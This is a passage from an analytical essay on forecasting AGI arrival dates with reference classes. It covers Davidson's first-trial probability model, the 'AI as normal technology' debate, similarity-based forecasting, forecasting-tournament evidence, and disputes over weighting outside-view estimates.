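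Hanson also argued that forecasts lie on a continuum rather than falling into two separate kinds. The continuum runs from abstractions close to surface features, such as how fast an economy grows, to abstractions about internal workings and longer chains of inference. He thought the important question was how well grounded the abstractions are. Yudkowsky relied on "intelligence" and "self-improving", and Hanson wanted to know what those words leave out and how well other people had done when they used them. This test is fair to both sides, and neither man cited a record of successful forecasts about events on this scale.

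Agreeing on a class would not have settled the disagreement, because the same cases give one forecast if the forecaster takes their average and another if the forecaster extends their trend. When the conversation turned to contact with aliens, Hanson thought earlier contacts were the obvious class. Yudkowsky replied that contacts had become more peaceful as technology advanced, and that someone could just as well extend that trend and predict extremely peaceful aliens, though he did not endorse that prediction. Hanson's steps and Roodman's curve reflect a similar choice about economic growth.

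Other critics said that refusing every reference class is itself a way of playing reference class tennis. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter accused Yudkowsky of putting AI in a class he had invented, made up of things best understood by studying their details and ignoring how similar things turned out. The commenter said this let him win the argument while pretending not to play. Yudkowsky replied that by this logic atheism is a religion and bald is a hair color.

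The reply is partly right, since declining to compare AI with anything does not produce a success rate. But reasoning from the details does have a track record. A commenter on the 2010 essay pointed out that smart people have made many predictions for what seemed like good reasons, and that these have done extremely badly. Anyone who relies on a causal story about AI has to explain why theirs should do better.

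### Is AI like electricity?

A newer version of the argument compares AI with electricity and the internet. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls these technologies normal even though they transformed society, and contrasts this view of AI with the idea of it as something like a separate species. General-purpose technologies have taken decades to spread through the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI.

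The essay gives a reason to expect AI to behave like the others. In slides that share its title, Narayanan divides the process into stages. Researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor, and early adopters make simple apps with them. Society adapts more deeply only after that. Faster research shortens the first stage but leaves the delays in the later ones. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025, gives the example of air traffic control. It still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the downsides of not modernizing it are obvious.

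Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", but they deny having sorted technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They say they only want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. That is still a choice of reference class, but they explain what its members have in common, so a critic can ask whether AI has it too.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that AI does not belong in the same class as earlier technologies. The essay accepts that economies may be slow to absorb a general-purpose technology, but says that earlier technologies complemented human thought, whereas AI emulates it. It also says that an argument from continuity, taken to its limit, would rule out any change bigger than those that have already happened. This second objection is stronger against taw than against Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely on the slowness of institutions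 as well as the lack of a precedent. Putting AI in its own category also leaves the forecaster with no past cases to count.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of examples. The pair had pointed to software for predicting sepsis and criminal reoffending, which institutions have been slow to modernize. The group thinks the most aggressive users will set the pace, especially AI companies that use AI in their own research. It expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, after which the old limits would no longer apply.

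Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the obstacles lie outside AI systems, so a better technical design cannot remove them. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026) repeated in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is such a discontinuity. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called advanced AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but still expected people and organizations to change too slowly for its effects to come all at once.

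Much of this dispute has no bearing on the date of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. AGI in Davidson's sense could arrive in 2030, and electricity could still be the right comparison for the decades afterwards. Electricity therefore belongs on the list of reference classes for forecasting transformative AI, but it is not evidence that AGI will arrive late.

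One of their arguments does concern capabilities. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because developers could not safely let them practice on real roads as freely as a chess program can play against itself. If AI has to learn many other skills through similarly limited real-world practice, AGI will take longer. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay comes from how much data current systems need, which could change. Self-driving cars are therefore a more useful comparison for AGI than electricity, although they are only one case.

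### Rules for admitting a class

The simplest precaution against choosing classes for the answers they imply is to write down the list before working out any dates. Otherwise a forecaster can easily drop a class because its date looks wrong, and find a respectable reason afterwards. This precaution works less well for people who have read the literature, since they already know roughly the dates that Davidson's and Hanson's classes imply. Suggestions from other people help, such as those Davidson got from reviewers. No list will be complete, and new comparisons keep appearing, such as the one in *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026).

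The list should include classes that point in different directions. For example, the class of ambitious technology projects gave Davidson mainly a lower limit, and he took an upper limit from classes such as technologies that transformed society. But a list isn't fair just because it has as many early classes as late ones. If most of the good evidence points to a late date, adding weak classes with early dates will make the forecast worse.

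For each class, the forecaster should be able to explain what causes its members to turn out alike and why that cause would also apply to AGI. Reference classes work because cases that look similar often have the same hidden causes. For example, mathematical conjectures might resemble AGI because both involve trained people working on a hard intellectual problem until somebody has the missing idea.

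taw's class does badly here. Perhaps people believe in new worlds out of hope or fear, which would explain why the beliefs keep failing. It would follow that belief in the Singularity is poor evidence for it, but not that the people building AI will fail. The drawback of asking for a mechanism is that it brings in the inside view, so people who disagree about how AI works will admit different classes.

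Yudkowsky suggested removing the labels, listing the underlying events as bare facts, and seeing how much they still indicate about the future. Hanson's series tracks doublings in brain size, then in the number of hunters and farmers, and finally in the size of the economy. The label "growth mode" hides this change in what is measured. The change may not invalidate the series, because population is a rough guide to output in early societies, but it makes the pattern less impressive.

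The same exercise helps with claims about how fast AI is spreading. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but many used it for tasks like transcribing notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. "Doctors are adopting AI" could describe either result. The word "normal" causes a similar problem. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that it is the wrong word for a view that allows for something like AGI within a few decades. Still, comparing two events requires some general description that fits both. Hanson preferred to try several descriptions and ask how reliable each had been.

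Classes that rely on the same events should count as one. Hanson's growth modes, Erdil's phase transitions and Davidson's transformative technologies all depend heavily on the farming and industrial revolutions. If a forecaster gives each of them a quarter of the weight and the last quarter to mathematical conjectures, three quarters of the forecast depends largely on the same two events. Grouping the three and giving the group the same weight as the conjectures reduces this to half. Without such a rule, anyone could strengthen a favorite class by splitting it into several. Deciding what overlaps takes judgment, though, because two models can draw on the same history and still add something different.

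Finally, the forecaster should check what the class implies for other technologies, as Davidson did. Suppose a class implies a 5% chance of success per year for AGI, and ten equally ambitious technologies are in progress. If they all had that chance, each would have about a 40% probability of arriving within ten years, so about four would arrive. Transformations of that size have been far rarer, so 5% is almost certainly too high for the class as a whole. That figure might still be right for AGI, but the forecaster would need evidence specific to AI.

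Classes that give late dates need the same check. A rule that unprecedented things do not happen would have ruled out powered flight and the moon landing. A rule that every widely useful technology takes decades to spread would have predicted the same for search engines and smartphones, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that they took off within years. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that getting a product to many people is much quicker than changing how they work. The check also depends on the forecaster's sense of what is absurd, which itself comes from the past. In 1700, that sense would probably have led people to reject a correct forecast of the Industrial Revolution.

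## Converting the classes into comparable probabilities

After listing the reference classes, the forecaster has to convert them to a common scale before weighting them. Doing so removes some of the apparent disagreements.

### What has to match

The same person could give AGI a 21% chance of arriving by 2036 in one forecast and a 4% chance in a later one. Someone who thought in 1956 that the first year of research had a 1 in 300 chance of producing AGI, and who planned to lower that figure as failures mounted, would have put the chance by 2036 at about 21%. Most of that probability was for years that have since passed without AGI, so at the end of 2020 the same person would give the remaining sixteen years about 4%.

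Forecasts are therefore comparable only if they assume no AGI up to the same date. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036, which combines several calculations, falls from 8% to 4.6% if one also rules out AGI by 2025. Part of the drop comes from having five fewer years in which AGI could arrive.

The forecasts also need the same starting date, because it determines how many failures each one counts. If the first year had a 1 in 100 chance, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 8.9% counting from 1956. It is 12% counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, and 3.3% counting from 1650, when philosophers were starting to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.2%, but this assumes that AGI was as likely to be built in a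 year of ancient history as in a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weighted the early years by population, economic growth or technological progress, everything before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the probability rose to between 4% and 5%.

Differences in the event being predicted are harder to fix. Hanson's and Roodman's growth models need an adjustment for the chance that AI causes the jump in growth, like the one Erdil made. People often skip this step. For example, Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to Davidson's model, lists his probabilities for AGI under the heading "TAI", for transformative AI.

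A reference class may give an estimate of the probability or only a bound on it. Bounds of "at least 1%" and "at most 9%" are compatible, and neither class supports their midpoint, 5%, as an estimate.

### One scale for every class

Davidson expresses each class as a first-trial probability, which can be written as 1/N. This is the chance of success he would have given the first year of AI research before seeing any failures. He assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, so each failure is evidence that this chance is lower.

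The method comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer amounts to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the share of days with a sunrise. Davidson uses a different imaginary record. With one "virtual success", the forecaster starts as if N attempts had taken place and one had succeeded, so the first real trial has a 1/N chance of success. Each failure adds one attempt to the record, so after f failures the chance for the next trial is 1/(N + f).

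To get the chance over several years, multiply the chances of failure. The first trial fails with probability (N − 1)/N, the next with probability N/(N + 1), the one after that with probability (N + 1)/(N + 2), and so on. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves (N − 1)/(N + n − 1) as the chance that n trials all fail. Subtracting from one gives

chance of success within n trials = n / (N + n − 1)

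Someone who has seen f failures is in the same position as someone who started with N + f instead of N, so

chance of success within the next k trials = k / (N + f + k − 1)

The first formula gives a probability of one half when n is N − 1, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 means even odds of success within 299 years. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. It would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson rejects it because ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly.

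He illustrates the conversion with invented figures. If 25% of hard computer science problems are solved within twenty years, 20/(N + 19) must equal 0.25, so N is 61 and the first-trial probability is 1/61. If fields of science and engineering have at least a 5% chance of reaching an ambitious goal within fifty years, 50/(N + 49) must be at least 0.05, so N is at most 951 and the first-trial probability is at least about 1/950.

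Converting from a chance over a fixed period also avoids a problem with Laplace's rule, whose answer depends on how time is divided into trials. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have ten years of records with no earthquakes. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 1 in 3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 10 in 21. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that avoids this problem, but they warn that it gives too high a probability when there is good reason to expect a long wait. For AGI by 2036 it gives 20%, the same as Laplace's rule with yearly trials. In Davidson's method, a 25% chance in twenty years gives an N of 61 with yearly trials and 721 with monthly trials, and both give an 11% chance of AGI by 2036.

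### The real classes on this scale

Davidson's optimistic estimate for ambitious technology projects (50% in fifty years) converts to about 1/50, and his conservative one (25% in a hundred) to about 1/300. As a lower bound he used 3% within a hundred years, or about 1/3000. (The summary of his report has a stricter bound, the 5% in fifty years from the invented example.)

The class of transformative technologies already gives a probability for a year like 1957. He used the lower of his two figures, 1/130, as the upper bound. The 9% ceiling in his summary corresponds to the rounder figure of 1/100.

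In the trial model, the yearly chance of success falls with each failure, so the model cannot match both the yearly rate of about 1/170 in Bergal's data on conjectures and the half-life of 117 years. Davidson matched the yearly rate by setting the first-trial probability to 1/170, which gives a half-life of 169 years. Matching the 117-year half-life instead would require a first-trial probability of 1/118 and raise the chance of AGI by 2036 from 6.4% to 8.1%.

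The table assumes yearly trials since 1956, one virtual success and no AGI by the end of 2020.

| Class | Kind of figure | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious projects | Lower bound | 1/3000 | 0.5% |
| Ambitious projects | Conservative estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| Ambitious projects | Optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| Technologies in progress in 2020 | Upper bound | 1/100 | 8.9% |
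| Technologies in progress in 2020 | Stricter upper bound | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| Transformative technologies | Upper bound | 1/130 | 7.7% |
| Mathematical conjectures | Estimate | 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson favors first-trial probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single guess. There were 64 failed trials from 1957 to 2020, and there are 16 more up to 2036, so the chances are

- for 1/100: 16/(100 + 64 + 15) = 8.9%
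- for 1/300: 16/(300 + 64 + 15) = 4.2%
- for 1/1000: 16/(1000 + 64 + 15) = 1.5%

The first-trial probability is easy to confuse with the chance of AGI by a given date. Epoch AI's guide at one point gives 4% as Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability, but 4% is his best guess for the chance by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would make the chance by 2036 about 15%.

The 64 failures also bring the forecasts closer together, from a tenfold difference in 1956 (1/100 versus 1/1000) to a sixfold difference by 2020. An optimist finds the failures more surprising and so lowers the forecast more.

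### Which disagreements remain

The lower bound of 1/3000 and the upper bound of 1/130 don't conflict, since 1/300 satisfies both. The optimistic estimate of 1/50 for ambitious projects does conflict with the upper bounds, and the rate of 1/170 for conjectures is too high for the stricter bound of 1/300. However, Davidson thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more in either direction. The estimate for ambitious projects is only 2.6 times the 1/130 limit, and the rate for conjectures is less than twice 1/300. None of these conflicts is larger than the uncertainty in the numbers.

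Some models outside Davidson's list also give more similar probabilities than they appear to. The Median Group's insight-counting model has a median after 3000, but drawing a straight line between its figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about 5% by 2036. The same calculation for Erdil's phase transitions gives between 4% and 5%, although for transformative AI rather than AGI. Both are close to the 4.2% from a first-trial probability of 1/300.

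METR's trend in task length still conflicts with all of them. If the trend leads to AGI at all, it does so around 2030, and no first-trial probability can reproduce that. Even if the first year of research had been almost certain to succeed, 64 years without success would leave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting researchers or computation instead of years, or starting the count later, can raise the figure, but those choices concern the unit and the starting date rather than which past cases resemble AGI.

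### How much each failure should count

The more virtual successes we assume, the more slowly failures lower the yearly chance. If the chance starts at 1/N, then with v virtual successes it falls to 1/(N + f/v) after f failures. Starting from 1/100, a hundred failures lower it to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1100 with 0.1.

Davidson chose by asking which of these changes seemed reasonable. If each year had a 1 in 100 chance, a hundred failures in a row would happen about 37% of the time. That is surprising enough to lower the estimate from 1/100 to below 1/110, but nowhere near enough to lower it to 1/1100. He settled on a range from 0.5 to 1.

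The number of virtual successes to use also depends on the reference classes. If AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members were all about equally hard, the forecaster could be confident in the starting figure and use many. AGI is instead loosely linked to several classes that differ from one another, which is a reason to use few.

Reducing the number of virtual successes from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6% if the first-trial probability is 1/300, and from 8.9% to 6.4% if it is 1/100. Holding the first-trial probability fixed overstates the effect for anyone who starts from a reference class. If the class suggests a roughly 50% chance in a hundred years, keeping that chance with 0.5 virtual successes means raising the first-trial probability from 1/100 to about 1/50, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 6.4% to 8.0%.

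### Where the trial model fits badly

The model has a very long tail. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, it gives a 20% chance that AGI takes more than 1,200 years from 1956, and about a 6% chance that it takes more than 5,000. Given no AGI by 2020, the median year of arrival is 2383. These long-run figures depend heavily on the number of virtual successes. With 0.5, the chance of AGI taking more than 1,200 years rises to 33%, but the probability of AGI by 2036 hardly changes. A probability for the next few decades is therefore a much better basis for comparing classes than a median.

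The long tail also makes the model unsuitable for anyone who thinks they know the latest point at which AGI will arrive. In Davidson's example, AGI needs at least 10^20 FLOP (single arithmetic operations), a forecaster is 90% sure it will take no more than 10^40, and each tenfold increase in computation is a trial. To leave only 10% for everything beyond 10^40, the model has to make early success very likely. It gives AGI a better than 50% chance by 10^23 FLOP, although nothing in the forecaster's beliefs favors the low end of the range. Davidson recommends spreading the probability evenly over the tenfold increases instead, which would put about 14% on the first three.

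Assuming a constant chance of success per trial also gives implausible results for the early years. It makes 1957 the most likely single year for AGI to have arrived, when researchers had barely started. A project with many parts should have almost no chance of success at first, then a rising chance as the parts come together.

### If AGI takes several steps

Davidson replies that this matters less than it seems, because models with several steps give similar forecasts to one-step models after a few decades. Suppose AGI requires two independent breakthroughs, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100. Each has about a 50% chance within a hundred years, so both together have about 25%, the same as a one-step model with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The chance that both would have arrived by 2020 is (64/163)², or 15.4%, and by 2036 it is (80/179)², or 20.0%. Given that at least one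 was still missing in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is (20.0 − 15.4)/(100 − 15.4), or 5.4%.

The one-step model gave 4.2%, so adding a step raises the forecast. Both models assign the same 25% to the first century, but the two-step model puts less of it in the early years and more in the later ones. With a hundred breakthroughs, the forecast is 6.9%. The yearly chances in the multi-step models come within a factor of two of the one-step model's after about 35 years of research, or about fifty years if the steps have to happen in order.

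The agreement depends on holding the chance over the first hundred years fixed. That is reasonable for ambitious technology projects, because the moon landing and the other examples also took many steps, and their completion times already include the delays. It is less reasonable for conjectures, which a single proof settles. Someone who thinks AGI needs far more separate advances than past projects did should lower the hundred-year figure, which will also lower the forecast for 2036.

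The calculation above also assumes that the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain, since one of the two breakthroughs might already have happened by 2020. If the forecaster knows that three independent breakthroughs are still missing after 64 years of attempts, the probability is much lower. Even with Laplace's generous first-trial probability of 1/2, each breakthrough has only a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, so the chance that all three arrive by then is 0.8%.

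That figure would be the same if AGI had needed a thousand breakthroughs and researchers had already made 997 of them, because if the breakthroughs are independent, success with some is no evidence of how hard the remaining three are. Davidson uses this example to show how strong the assumption is. Real obstacles in AI are unlikely to be independent, since the same researchers, methods and computers can help with several at once. He also concedes that he tested only a few kinds of multi-step model and that others might differ by more than a factor of two.

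## Setting the weights by judgment

Davidson's four reference classes give different first-trial probabilities even on a common scale, from a lower bound of 1/3000 to an optimistic estimate of 1/50. To combine them into one forecast, someone has to decide how much weight to give each class.

### What a weight measures

A reference class should get a large weight if learning its record should change a forecast about AGI a lot. The amount of data matters, but even a long record should count for little if the class has little bearing on AGI. This is why Davidson ranked mathematical conjectures last, even though he had his best data on them.

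His comments on the classes concern whether AGI is a typical or an extreme member of the class, whether the probability follows from the record, and whether the members are similar enough in difficulty for their average to be a good guide to any one of them. Ambitious technology projects, the class he ranked first, are somewhat weak on all three points. AGI may be harder than the other projects, the list of eleven successes leaves out the failures, and some scientific fields succeed more often than others. He still thought it clearly relevant that a serious field is trying to build AGI.

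Davidson considered the technologies that researchers were working toward in 2020 a highly relevant class in principle, but he trusted the numbers so little that he rated it only weakly informative. He rated the class of transformative technologies slightly higher, as "somewhat informative". He believes that a technology's impact is a clue to how hard it is to develop. This class can also be used to turn a common objection, that anything with as large an effect as AGI must be unrealistic, into an upper limit on AGI's probability, though the limit is imprecise because the class has at most two past cases.

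Davidson thought all four arguments were fairly weak. He picked these classes because he could get a somewhat meaningful figure out of each, not because they were the most relevant. A class that gets no weight in his forecast may be one he had no usable data for.

### From a ranking to a range

Davidson did not find a precise formula useful for combining the four classes, and one would have been hard to apply. Two of the classes give only upper limits, which can't be averaged with an estimate. Even two proper estimates can be averaged in several ways. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the optimistic and conservative first-trial probabilities for ambitious projects, 1/50 and 1/300. Averaging these gives about 1/86, and a 9.7% chance of AGI by 2036. Averaging the denominators, 50 and 300, gives 1/175, and a 6.3% chance. Averaging the resulting chances of AGI by 2036, 12.4% and 4.2%, gives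 8.3%.

He settled informally on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and favored the higher end. He wrote that if he had to pick a number, it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". The top of the range matches the looser limit from technologies in progress. The 1/300 matches the conservative estimate for ambitious projects and is also roughly in the middle of the range, at about a third of 1/100 and three times 1/1000. The bottom of the range matches none of the figures in his comparison of the four classes.

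Whether a forecaster gives the weight to the best class or the worst one makes less difference than how they read the best class's record. A forecaster who trusted only the conjectures, Davidson's least informative class, would get a 6.4% chance of AGI by 2036. One who trusted only ambitious projects, the best class, would get 4.2% using the conservative estimate and 12% using the optimistic one.

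Davidson also sometimes started from what seemed a reasonable probability of AGI by a given year and used it to narrow the range of inputs. He avoided first-trial probabilities far above 1/100 partly because they make the long failure to build AGI so surprising that a forecaster should start to suspect AGI is impossible. Checking a method against its results is sensible, but it means that his range partly reflects his view about AGI as well as the four classes.

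### Weighting single cases by similarity

Weighting whole classes is crude, because some members of a class may resemble AGI much more than others. A finer method is to rate each past case for its similarity to AGI and give the most similar cases the most weight. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) tested a method of this kind, called similarity-based forecasting.

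Suppose three earlier films earned $20 million, $60 million and $200 million, and people rate their similarity to a new film at 8, 5 and 1 out of 10. The plain average is about $93 million, but the average weighted by similarity is (8 × 20 + 5 × 60 + 1 × 200)/14, or about $47 million, because the $200 million film hardly resembles the new one.

*Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) describes a real test of the method on nineteen films that opened in many theaters. In online surveys, moviegoers with no special expertise read a short summary of each film's plot, stars and other main features, then judged how similar it was to films already released. Forecasts based on their ratings were on average twice as accurate as those from expert opinion and standard regression. The method was especially good at spotting films that would earn little.

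Lovallo and colleagues also studied private-equity investors, and found that a whole reference class of analogies worked better than the few analogies an investor already knew. McKinsey's *Taking the “outside view”* describes what appears to be the same experiment. Members of an investment group first forecast the return on one of their current investments by working through the steps it would take to succeed, and their median forecast was about 50%. They then compared the investment with categories of similar ones, and saw that they were expecting more than twice the return of the most similar category. Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns* reports that the investors promptly lowered their forecasts when they learned of the gap.

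People rarely make such comparisons unprompted. When McKinsey asked the head of a major film studio how many earlier films he typically used to forecast revenue, he answered "One", and the most he had ever used was two. Courtney and colleagues warn that it is natural for decision makers to fixate on the one analogy that supports what they already want to do. Listing many cases and rating each one makes that harder.

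Nineteen films are not a large sample, but the twofold gain in accuracy is good evidence for similarity weighting where there are many earlier cases with known outcomes. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest outcomes on the list, which hardly matters for films but is a problem for AGI. Davidson's examples of fast-moving fields took 21 years (to a nuclear power plant), 30 years (to an understanding of how cells use DNA) and 69 years (to the moon landing). Counting from 1956, any weighting of these three gives a date between 1977 and 2025, and all of those years have passed. To get a later date, the forecaster has to add longer projects or unfinished ones such as fusion power, which have no completion time to average. A method like the one Bergal's group used for conjectures could include unfinished projects, with each case counted according to its similarity.

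It is also unclear whose ratings to trust. Moviegoers presumably know which films appeal to the same audience, but nobody has shown that people can judge which inventions will take equally long. A forecaster could test this by hiding the date of each finished project in turn and predicting it from the others. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) does something comparable for companies, choosing the peer groups whose predicted spread of sales best matches the actual spread. Bad results would be a reason to drop the ratings, though good results on old inventions wouldn't show that the ratings work for AGI.

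McKinsey is more optimistic, and holds that even ground-breaking innovations have a reference class. Its example is the music company EMI, which bet on a new medical scanner in the 1970s, took about five years to release it, and lost out to competitors with better sales networks. Earlier product launches could well have warned EMI about these problems, but its researcher Godfrey Hounsfield had already developed the technology. Predicting when AGI will arrive is like predicting in 1950 when somebody would invent such a scanner, which would have been much harder.

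### What the forecasting tournaments found

Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community sponsored tournaments in which forecasters gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical events. Some of them received a training module of less than an hour, called CHAMPS KNOW, whose first item was to look for comparison classes, another name for reference classes. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that the training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over a control group in each of the four years. It measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened.

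That is a good result for an hour of training. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning about reference classes, because the module taught several skills at once, and Chang and colleagues left it to later work to separate their effects. According to the course notes *Better forecasting*, the project also trained some forecasters to develop scenarios by questioning assumptions, identifying the forces at work, and considering the best and worst cases. Their accuracy improved by about 10%, roughly as much as that of the people who learned about reference classes and base rates, so an hour of instruction in almost any careful method may help.

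The forecasters' own records provide more direct evidence. The trained forecasters noted which parts of the training they had used for each prediction, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that accuracy was better when they used comparison classes and worse when they used post-mortem analysis. These techniques did not necessarily cause the differences. Forecasters may have done post-mortems because their earlier forecasts had gone badly, and they may have used comparison classes mostly on questions that had obvious ones, which could have been easier anyway.

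The questions generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill someone in 2013. AI Impacts notes that the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. A forecaster could count the incidents of earlier years and soon find out whether the resulting probability was any good. The tournaments therefore support looking up how often something happens, but they provide little evidence that people can divide weight sensibly among farming, the moon landing and number theory, because no forecaster has had feedback on doing so.

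### How individual forecasters have done it

People who want a single number have had to set the weights by judgment. Davidson reported his results for 2036 partly because Karnofsky had estimated in 2016 that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. Karnofsky's figure was a personal judgment, while Davidson's central estimate of 8% comes from a formal model and concerns AGI, so anyone who takes both seriously still has to decide how much weight to give each.

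An amateur forecaster spent about forty hours on this kind of weighing and posted all the steps online. The forecaster's outside view gave 30% weight to a version of Davidson's model, 10% to a 2016 survey of AI researchers, 10% to people who expected transformative AI soon, 10% to a person who expected it late, and the rest to other forecasts. The forecaster then listed possible biases and, by gut feeling, moved the outside view back by seven years. This correction itself felt like an inside view, so the forecaster applied it to only half of the outside view. The final mix was 20% inside view, 40% corrected outside view and 40% uncorrected outside view. It gave transformative AI about a 5% chance by 2030 and a 20% chance by 2050.

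Publishing the steps let other people find the weak ones. One reader objected that giving 10% each to early and late forecasters samples existing opinions without judging the reasoning behind them. The reader suggested attaching a reason to each weight, for example that the person is well informed and that the forecaster can't find the flaw in their argument. Others noticed that the forecaster deferred to the community on when AGI would arrive but strongly disagreed with it on what AGI would do, giving a 57% chance that AGI would not transform the world. A commenter who knew the subject called even 10% a stretch. The forecaster's disagreement may be defensible, but the weights for deferring were meant to determine how much such disagreements count, and the forecaster had applied them only to the timing question. The forecaster acknowledged that the results were not robust and were especially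 sensitive to the choice and weighting of the outside forecasts.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives weight to the outside view in a looser way. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He bases the early dates mainly on METR's trend in task length and similar evidence. He leaves the remaining 25% for after 2045 because he may be fundamentally wrong about everything, because he applies a rule of thumb that nothing ever happens, and because some smart people, including the proponents of AI as a normal technology, think a late date possible. He also follows the later of the forecasts by two people at the AI Futures Project, partly for what he calls "cowardly Outside View reasons".

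That allowance isn't based on a reference class, but Alexander does use one to estimate how long AGI would take to spread through the economy once it exists. Personal computers took about twenty years, and AI has so far spread faster than they did on nearly every measure, so he guesses about ten. A single case is a weak basis for an estimate, but a critic can look up how fast computers spread. It is much harder to check how much probability to set aside for being wrong about everything.

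### Kokotajlo's objection

*Taboo "Outside View"* argues against using the term for things like Alexander's allowance. In 2019, Kokotajlo had summarized the tournament research and urged people to use the outside view far more than came naturally. In 2021, he thought the idea was doing more harm than good among people who discuss AI. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" still involved a reference class. People also used the term for extending a trend, deferring to experts or to the crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting any claim that sounds like science fiction. Cotra's model appears on both his list of things people call the outside view and his list of things people call the inside view.

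He thinks the term gives all of these practices a good reputation that only reference class forecasting has earned. One of these practices is correcting for bias. The original finding was that people can overcome their optimism by looking at how similar projects turned out. Someone who adds seven years to a forecast because they feel the AI community is too excitable has not looked at any similar projects. They chose the size of the correction by intuition, and they may not have considered biases in the other direction.

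Kokotajlo also objects to the amateur forecaster's procedure of making some outside-view and some inside-view forecasts and averaging them with intuitive weights. He says neither Tetlock's advice nor the tournaments support it. He is right as far as the published results go. They show gains from training people on questions with good base rates, but the weights in an AGI forecast have never had a comparable test.

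Nobody can avoid weighting the reference classes. A person who relies on METR's trend and ignores the history of technology has given the trend a weight of 100% and the history a weight of zero. Someone who calls all the classes useless and goes with a hunch has given the hunch all the weight. A weight of zero needs a reason as much as a weight of 30% does, and weights are easier to criticize when they are stated.

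The reply succeeds against anyone who treats refusing to average as the neutral choice, but it doesn't show that the tournaments support intuitive averages. Kokotajlo also accepts weighting. His list of recommended phrases includes one for giving a compelling model only 50% of the weight so that other models still count, and he thinks every method on his two lists is appropriate in some situations. He just wants people to name the method they are using. The reply also leaves out an alternative to averaging. Two forecasts may disagree because one contains a mistake, and someone who looks for it may be able to discard that forecast, whereas averaging would keep part of the error.

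A critical reviewer of the essay still found the old distinction very helpful and thought a permanent ban was too strong. The reviewer suggested that people pause before using the term and consider whether a more specific one would do. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his stronger version. Another reader kept both terms to mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, but dropped any suggestion that science has endorsed one of them. That usage seems reasonable, but it removes the main argument for giving the outside view a large weight by default, so the weight on each reference class then needs its own justification.

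### Finding out whether the answer is driving the weights

Davidson's three questions are a good place to start if the forecaster answers them before looking at the probabilities. For each class, the forecaster scores how typical AGI is, how sound the inference is and how alike the members are, and writes down a reason for each score. A second set of scores from people who haven't read the literature is also useful. They could work from short descriptions without names or dates, as the moviegoers worked from plot summaries. If the two sets of scores differ mainly on the classes with the earliest or latest dates, the forecaster's preferences are a likely cause.

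Once the scores are fixed, the forecaster can check them by imagining different probabilities. The record of mathematical conjectures might, for example, have implied a first-trial probability of 1/20 instead of 1/170. A forecaster who would then call conjectures irrelevant to AGI was probably never weighting them by relevance. This reaction can be reasonable, because an absurd result is some evidence that the inference is faulty, and Davidson used his results in a similar way. But the rule should apply in both directions, so someone who would reject the class at 1/20 for being too high should also be able to name a figure that would be too low.

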